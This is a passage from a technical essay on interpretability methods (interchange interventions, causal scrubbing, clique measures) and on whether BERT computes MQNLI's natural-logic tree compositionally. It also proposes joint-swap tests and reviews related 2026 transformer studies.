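The theory also allows for imperfect agreement. To quantify it, researchers choose a measure of similarity between the states of the two models, a probability distribution over the interventions, and a statistic that summarizes the results. For IIA, similarity is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they don't, and the statistic is the average.

These choices can change the conclusion considerably. Geiger and colleagues consider a model that adds two whole numbers and a simplified version that works only with multiples of ten. Suppose the simplified version rounds each number down before adding. For 17 + 25, the exact sum is 42, which rounds down to 40, but the simplified version gives 10 + 20 = 30. The discrepancy is 10 whenever the last digits add up to at least 10 and 0 otherwise. If all combinations of last digits are equally likely, the average is 4.5. A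 stricter definition by Beckers and colleagues uses the maximum, which is 10.

The clique measure requires exact agreement but restricts the interventions to a subset of the examples. Geiger and colleagues argue that the right standard depends on the purpose. For safety, some inputs may require a perfectly faithful interpretation, while an approximate one may be enough for others.

This framework helps explain what a score of 80% means, but it does not resolve the problem raised by the non-linear theorem, which is that an unrestricted map can reach 100% for any algorithm. None of the three choices measures how much freedom the researchers had in finding the alignment, so that has to be judged separately. The 2021 method compares well with later methods in this respect.

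### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, Chan and colleagues introduced causal scrubbing, another test of such hypotheses. Researchers propose an algorithm and state which parts of the network correspond to its variables. They replace the information passing through every connection. For connections the hypothesis includes, the replacement comes from a random input on which the corresponding variable has the same value as on the base input. For all other connections, it can come from any input. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform about as well as before.

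The 2021 swaps changed one site and left every other route through BERT intact. Scrubbing has the advantage of disturbing the other routes too, so a second copy of a relation in an unexpected column could not maintain performance undetected.

However, Geiger and colleagues point out that scrubbing never intervenes on the algorithm. It uses the algorithm only to determine which inputs are interchangeable. For the base with "stale bread" and "bread", the replacement at the NP_Obj site would always come from an example with forward entailment. An interchange intervention instead inserts reverse entailment and checks that the answer changes from contradiction to neutral.

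Scrubbing can still reject some algorithms that give the right outputs. Suppose an addition network stores x + y, but the hypothesis is that it stores y + z. For the base input (1, 2, 3), scrubbing can take the stored value from the source input (4, 1, 4), because y + z is 5 in both. The network then adds the source's x + y, which is 5, to the base's z, which is 3. It outputs 8 instead of 6, and the error counts against the hypothesis.

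Causal scrubbing is poor at rejecting a hypothesis that is too detailed. It replaces activations only with those from examples that agree on the proposed variable, so the more a variable records about the input, the fewer replacements are allowed. If every variable records the whole input, each replacement along the proposed connections comes from an identical example, and any network passes as long as the hypothesis includes all its connections. For example, the NP_Obj site could hold the four object words or only the relation between the object noun phrases. The first account allows fewer replacements, so it passes whenever the second does. Interchange interventions cannot separate the two either, because both predict the same label after every swap.

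## The argument from swaps to compositional structure

The swaps suggest that BERT stores the relation between the object noun phrases at the site in layer 4. Geiger and colleagues concluded more broadly that BERT's representations encode the compositional structure of MQNLI. Even if BERT does store this relation, whether the broader conclusion follows depends on what "structure" means, because a network can use one of the tree's relations without computing the others as the tree does.

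### The argument step by step

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* does not list its premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The hardest split keeps the test combinations out of the training set, so a network can't do well on the test by recalling training examples.
2. BERT labelled 88.5% of the test examples correctly.
3. The natural-logic tree labels every example correctly, and a simple learner can fill in the tree's tables from the same training data.
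4. BERT may therefore have learned an approximation of the tree.
5. For almost every node, there is a site and a set of examples on which BERT agrees with the single-node submodel after every swap. For NP_Obj, the set has 383 of 1,000 examples.
6. So BERT's representations encode the compositional structure of the task.

BERT's test score only motivates the hypothesis in step 4, so the rest of the argument depends on the swaps. They test whether the network internally treats pairs of phrases in the same relation as interchangeable, which could let it handle combinations it has never seen. BERT could have failed this test, as the BiLSTM did. Models that consider only the object nouns or only the object adjectives fit BERT less than half as well as NP_Obj does.

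The researchers do not specify whether the 1,000 examples used in the swaps came from the training set or the test set, so the test score may not apply to them. This gap is small, because even if BERT had memorized the labels of both examples in a pair, that would not give it the answer when a vector from one is placed in the other.

The step to the conclusion is harder to defend. The abstract presents it as something the experiments demonstrate, while the paper's last paragraph calls the work a "suggestive case study". The conclusion could mean at least three things, which the sentences about bakers illustrate:

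| Claim | What BERT would have to do |
|---|---|
| Use | keep the relation between "stale bread" and "bread" in a vector, and use it to find the label |
| Building | work out the relation between "happily eats some stale bread" and "eats some bread" from the relations between their noun phrases and verb phrases |
| Same rule | compare "baker" with "angry baker" in the same way as "stale bread" with "bread" |

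The evidence for use is good, at least for NP_Obj and the 383 examples. But a system that computes the meaning of a whole from the meanings of its parts must also build larger relations from smaller ones. If it has a general method for noun phrases, it should apply the same rule to subjects and objects.

### Testing each node on its own

The researchers tested each node with a separate submodel. The submodel for NP_Obj contains neither QP_Obj nor NegP, so BERT's agreement with it can't show that BERT computes either of them from NP_Obj.

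The researchers call this a crucial difference from their addition example, in which a single model contained both intermediate values. Their detailed description of BERT is also more cautious than the abstract. In it, BERT combines the four object words into a relation, then combines that relation with the remaining input words, not with other relations.

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that interchange intervention accuracy, a measure of success, uses only the output of the high-level model and ignores the model's variables, mechanisms and causal graph. Clique size, another such measure, has the same limitation.

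#### A network with two routes

Imagine a network that labels every MQNLI pair correctly in the following way:

- At site L₁, it computes NP_Obj from the four object words.
- At site L₂, it computes QP_Obj directly from the ten words in the two predicates, without reading L₁.
- If the premise begins with "every" or "not every", it finds the label from L₁ and the other 14 words.
- If the premise begins with "some" or "no", it finds the label from L₂ and the other eight words.

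When the 2021 tests are run on this network, every swap at L₁ succeeds among examples whose premise begins with "every" or "not every", so these examples form a clique for NP_Obj. The remaining examples form a clique for QP_Obj at L₂. If each group makes up half of the sample, both nodes score at least 50%, more than any node scored in BERT. Yet the network never uses NP_Obj to compute QP_Obj, and it uses only one of them to find the label on any given input.

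To learn to compute QP_Obj directly, a network would not need a separate entry for each of the more than 10¹⁷ combinations that the ten words allow. It could first compare the words in pairs, which gives two possible results for the nouns, two for the verbs, four for the adjectives, four for the adverbs and 16 for the quantifiers. A single step would then have to handle 2 × 2 × 4 × 4 × 16 = 1,024 cases. This network would compare words but skip the relations between noun phrases and between verb phrases.

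The hardest split probably keeps some of these 1,024 cases out of the training data, and a network that builds QP_Obj from smaller relations would handle the missing cases more easily than one that doesn't. BERT's test score is therefore some indirect evidence that BERT builds QP_Obj this way. The score also depended on phrase supervision, which included labels for QP_Obj.

Real networks can mix strategies as well. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) studied two-step questions, such as finding the birth year of a book's author from the title. Language models sometimes computed the intermediate answer, in this case the author, and sometimes reached the final answer with no readily detectable trace of it. Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 to add three numbers, and different simple models also fitted it on different inputs.

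### What the three labels hide

BERT has only three labels for the seven relations between full sentences, so no swap can show whether it distinguishes all seven. For example, equivalence and forward entailment both count as entailment.

Inside the tree, the differences do matter, but a single answer may not reveal them. Take the base about stale bread again:

- Premise: every baker happily eats some stale bread.
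- Hypothesis: some angry baker does not eat some bread.

If a swap changes NP_Obj to reverse entailment, the tree compares "happily eats some bread" with "eats some stale bread" at QP_Obj. Neither entails the other, so QP_Obj becomes independence and the label becomes neutral. But the label would also be neutral if QP_Obj wrongly became reverse entailment. BERT can therefore give the expected answer after the swap even if it computes the wrong relation at QP_Obj, or computes no such relation at all.

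Using several bases helps. Let P and Q be the predicates that NegP compares. Two simple bases are enough to distinguish all seven relations at that node:

| Relation of P to Q | "every baker P", "every baker Q" | "no baker P", "no baker Q" |
|---|---|---|
| equivalence | entailment | entailment |
| forward entailment | entailment | neutral |
| reverse entailment | neutral | entailment |
| negation | contradiction | contradiction |
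| alternation | contradiction | neutral |
| cover | neutral | contradiction |
| independence | neutral | neutral |

We can therefore identify what a vector represents from the three labels if the sample contains suitable bases. A clique without such bases might show only that BERT separates two or three groups of relations. The researchers did not report which bases their cliques contained.

### Tests that could decide

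#### Looking for shared examples

The easiest test checks whether BERT uses two relations on the same inputs, as it should if it builds one from the other. This test uses swaps that the researchers had already run, but the published scores do not show that BERT passes it. The cliques for NP_Obj, NegP, VP and NP_Subj contain 383, 118, 114 and 67 examples. These total 682, so the cliques may not overlap at all, even if they all come from the same 1,000 examples.

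One could check this by drawing a graph for two nodes at once, joining two examples only if the swaps succeed in both directions at both sites. A large clique would show that the two submodels hold on the same inputs, provided that the same bases have impactful swaps at both nodes. Without that condition, even the two-route network could produce a large overlap, because examples whose label never depends on NP_Obj can join the clique for NP_Obj even though the network ignores L₁ for them.

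Even a large overlap with many impactful swaps would not show that one relation comes from the other. Showing that requires a single experiment that includes both sites.

#### Holding the higher node fixed

In the tree, NP_Obj can affect the label only through QP_Obj. If QP_Obj keeps its original value, changing NP_Obj should make no difference. Let L₁ and L₂ now be the sites for NP_Obj and QP_Obj in BERT, with L₂ in a later layer. For a base b and a source s, the prediction is

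BERT(b, L₁ ← v₁(s), L₂ ← v₂(b)) = label of b

where v₁(s) is the vector at L₁ for the source, and v₂(b) is the vector at L₂ from an ordinary run on the base. The test should use only pairs for which the swap at L₁ changes the answer when L₂ is free to respond.

When the base is the stale-bread example and the source has reverse entailment, the tree predicts that the answer stays "contradiction". The two-route network would answer "neutral", because this premise begins with "every" and the network takes NP_Obj directly from L₁.

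#### Reading the effect at the next site

A second test checks whether the higher node gets the right value:

1. Run BERT on the stale-bread base with reverse entailment inserted at L₁.
2. Record the resulting vector at L₂.
3. Insert that vector at L₂ in a run on a third example, with "some baker eats some bread" as both premise and hypothesis.

The answer for the third example is normally "entailment". If BERT builds QP_Obj from NP_Obj, the recorded vector should represent independence, and the answer should change to "neutral". In the two-route network, L₂ would still represent the original forward entailment, so the answer would stay the same.

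Both tests need a known site for QP_Obj. The 2021 paper does not identify one in its main results, but the BERT that Geiger and colleagues later trained with swaps has one above the premise's verb. Researchers could search the layers below that site for NP_Obj and then run the tests.

A swap test without a QP_Obj site would also be possible on the 2021 BERT model, because phrase supervision had trained it to label the relation between two predicates when everything else is masked. The researchers could have given it "happily eats some stale bread" and "eats some bread", swapped only the vector for NP_Obj, and checked whether the label changed from forward entailment to independence. This test could use all seven relations as answers, but it would show how BERT processes isolated phrases, which might differ from how it processes full sentences.

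#### Swapping two nodes together

A third test is the joint swap mentioned earlier, with VP from one source and NP_Obj from another. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* defines such interventions for any number of non-overlapping sets of variables. Here the equation is

g(VP from s₁, NP_Obj from s₂, the other 10 words of b) = BERT(b, L_VP ← v(s₁), L_NP ← v(s₂))

The most useful bases are those for which neither swap is enough by itself. For example:

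- Premise: some baker eats some bread.
- Hypothesis: some baker happily eats some stale bread.

The label is neutral because the baker might eat only fresh bread or might eat without enjoying it. Changing NP_Obj to equivalence removes only the first possibility, and changing VP to equivalence removes only the second. After both changes, the label should be entailment.

Passing this test would show that BERT can combine the two relations, but not that it does so at QP_Obj, because a network that sends VP and NP_Obj separately to the final step would also pass. The test therefore complements the other two.

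### The closest experiments on other transformers

Nobody seems to have run these tests on MQNLI, but three studies from 2026 come close with other tasks.

#### Two intermediate values at once

*Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2026) studies negation in natural language inference with two language models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini. The sentences it uses have a subject, verb and object, as in "John did not visit PlaceA." Given that sentence, "John visited PlaceA" is false, while "John visited PlaceB" is unknown.

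The proposed algorithm has two intermediate values. The first, m, is 1 if the sentences describe the same event and 0 if they don't. The second, ρ, is +1 if both sentences are affirmative or both are negated, and −1 otherwise. The answer depends on their product:

m × ρ = +1: true
m × ρ = −1: false
m × ρ = 0: unknown

The researchers used distributed alignment search to find a set of 64 directions for each value. They first tested each value separately, but noted that finding both values does not show that the model combines them.

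In the joint test, the base sentences described different events, so the original answer was "unknown". One source supplied m = 1. Another supplied ρ, and it too had the answer "unknown" because its events did not match. The model should then answer "true" or "false" according to the inserted ρ. The table shows how often it did, in percent:

| Model | Expected answer | Better of the two single swaps | Both swaps |
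|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 Mini | false | 0.5 | 62.8 |
| Phi-4 Mini | true | 12.5 | 92.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | false | 0.7 | 92.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | true | 2.8 | 98.5 |

The two values interact, which no test of a single node could have shown. But a further experiment casts doubt on the product rule. The researchers took bases with matching events and replaced only ρ, using sources whose events did not match. When the source and base had the same ρ, the answer should have stayed the same, but it did so in only 0.1% to 13.5% of cases. The directions for ρ therefore do not have the same meaning when events match as when they don't, and the joint test had also taken ρ from sources without a match. Doan and colleagues conclude that the two values interact, but not that the models multiply them.

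The task is also simpler than MQNLI, with only one combining step and no quantifiers. The proposed algorithm would return "unknown" for "No one visited PlaceA" and "John visited PlaceA", although the two sentences contradict each other.

#### Removing a lower relation

A study of months comes closest to changing NP_Obj and reading the effect at QP_Obj. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, gave language models sentences about a conference that lasts from January 13 to March 13, "the same time as between May 13 and". The answer is July. With A, B and C for the three months in the prompt, the task has two steps:

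interval = B − A
answer = C + interval

Both steps wrap around after December. Llama-3.1-8B, the main model in the study, ranked the correct month first in 62.2% of cases and in its top three in 85.4%.

The researchers ran all combinations of months and used averages to split the vector at the last token into parts. The part that depends jointly on A and B is

h_AB = (average over C) − (overall average) − h_A − h_B

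where h_A and h_B are the separate contributions of the first two months. What remains after subtracting the overall average and all contributions of single months and pairs depends on all three months together. In the middle layers, h_AB mostly reflected the interval. The three-month part came to reflect the answer at around layer 18, where it also became much larger.

To test whether the later part depends on the earlier one, they removed h_AB at layer 15, let the model continue, and split the vectors again in every later layer. The three-month part no longer rose sharply at layer 18. It became somewhat more organized by the answer in later layers, but stayed much smaller than usual. This is good evidence that the model uses the interval to build its representation of the answer.

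However, removing a relation is a weaker test than replacing it. Removal shows that the later representation depends on the earlier one, but not that the later one takes the value the algorithm predicts. Arora and colleagues also shifted the interval by a chosen number of months, which moved the model's prediction toward the correspondingly shifted month. In that experiment they measured the effect on the prediction, not on the representation at layer 18. Combining the two experiments would have fully tested building.

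#### Intermediate values that the output does not read

The third study found a network that does not seem to follow the expected steps. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to find one digit of a number N written in base B. The position D counts from the right, starting at 0. The answer is

⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and mod gives the remainder. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the result is 15. The formula suggests computing B^D, dividing N by it, rounding down and taking the remainder.

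The transformers answered 99.83% of the test questions correctly. Linear probes at the token for D also predicted the intermediate values, B^D almost perfectly and the quotient N / B^D with an R² of 0.96, where 1 would be perfect.

The researchers then replaced what the output positions read from that token, using sources that differed from the base in only one of the three inputs. If the output positions read the quotient there, changing N, B or D should affect the answer. The answer never changed when only N or only B differed, but it changed to the source's answer in 99.84% of cases when only D differed. The token contained the quotient, but the output positions used only the digit position from it. A search for the most important connections suggested that N, B and D mostly reach the output positions separately and are combined there.

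Sources that differ from the base in one input would be useful for BERT as well. At the NP_Obj site above "stale", the source could match the base except for the hypothesis's object noun. If the source has "idea" where the base has "bread", and inserting its vector at this site changes the answer, the vector must carry information about that noun. The other columns would also be less likely to conflict with the inserted vector than in the 2021 swaps, where base and source usually had different words throughout.

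### One rule for every noun phrase?

If BERT used the same rule for NP_Subj and NP_Obj, as the tree does, both relations should be about equally easy to locate. Instead, NP_Obj scored 38.3% and NP_Subj 6.7%. VP, which combines an adverb and a verb by the same rule, scored 11.4%.

This counts against a shared rule, but not decisively. The limited search may have missed the subject relation. The nodes also have different positions in the tree. NP_Subj feeds directly into the final step, while the effect of NP_Obj can disappear at QP_Obj or NegP. If swaps at NP_Subj change the algorithm's answer more often, a large clique is harder to find there. Comparing success rates on impactful swaps alone would reduce this problem.

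Equal scores would not have settled the question either, because BERT could have learned two separate procedures that give the same results. A more direct test is to move a vector between positions. For example, one could take a vector that represents forward entailment at the NP_Obj site and insert it at the NP_Subj site in the run on the stale-bread base. The tree would then treat the subjects as "angry baker" and "baker", and the answer should change from contradiction to neutral.

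Geiger and colleagues used such swaps in 2022 to train a network on the image task with four handwritten digits. They inserted the vector for a digit in one corner at the site for another corner, and trained the network to treat it as the same digit. This made a large difference:

| Training | Test accuracy | IIA on training data | IIA on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| swaps within and between corners | 93.93% | 99.00% | 94.85% |
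| swaps only within the same corner | 0.09% | 99.47% | 16.88% |

Training with swaps in each corner separately gave almost perfect results on familiar images, but the network did not learn to treat a digit the same way in corners where it had never seen it. BERT could have high scores for both NP_Subj and NP_Obj and still fail in a similar way.

A failed transfer between positions would be harder to interpret, because BERT adds position information to its input vectors and may encode the same relation differently for subjects and objects. The study of months offers a way to check for this. It replaced the part of the vector that represents an interval between months with the corresponding part from a question about hours, which usually restored some of the accuracy lost by removing the original part. Moving the three-month part, which represents the answer, was much less reliable. Fitting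 a rotation to align the two sets of vectors made this transfer work better on new prompts. For BERT, one could fit such a rotation between the subject and object sites on some words and test it on others.

Doan and colleagues found that sharing can also be partial. They learned the directions for ρ only from sentences with "did not". When they inserted values from those sentences into sentences with other forms of negation, such as "never" and "failed to", the directions still worked at least 98.3% of the time. But they did not transfer reliably between matching and non-matching events. BERT might likewise use one rule for object noun phrases across many different words but handle subjects differently.
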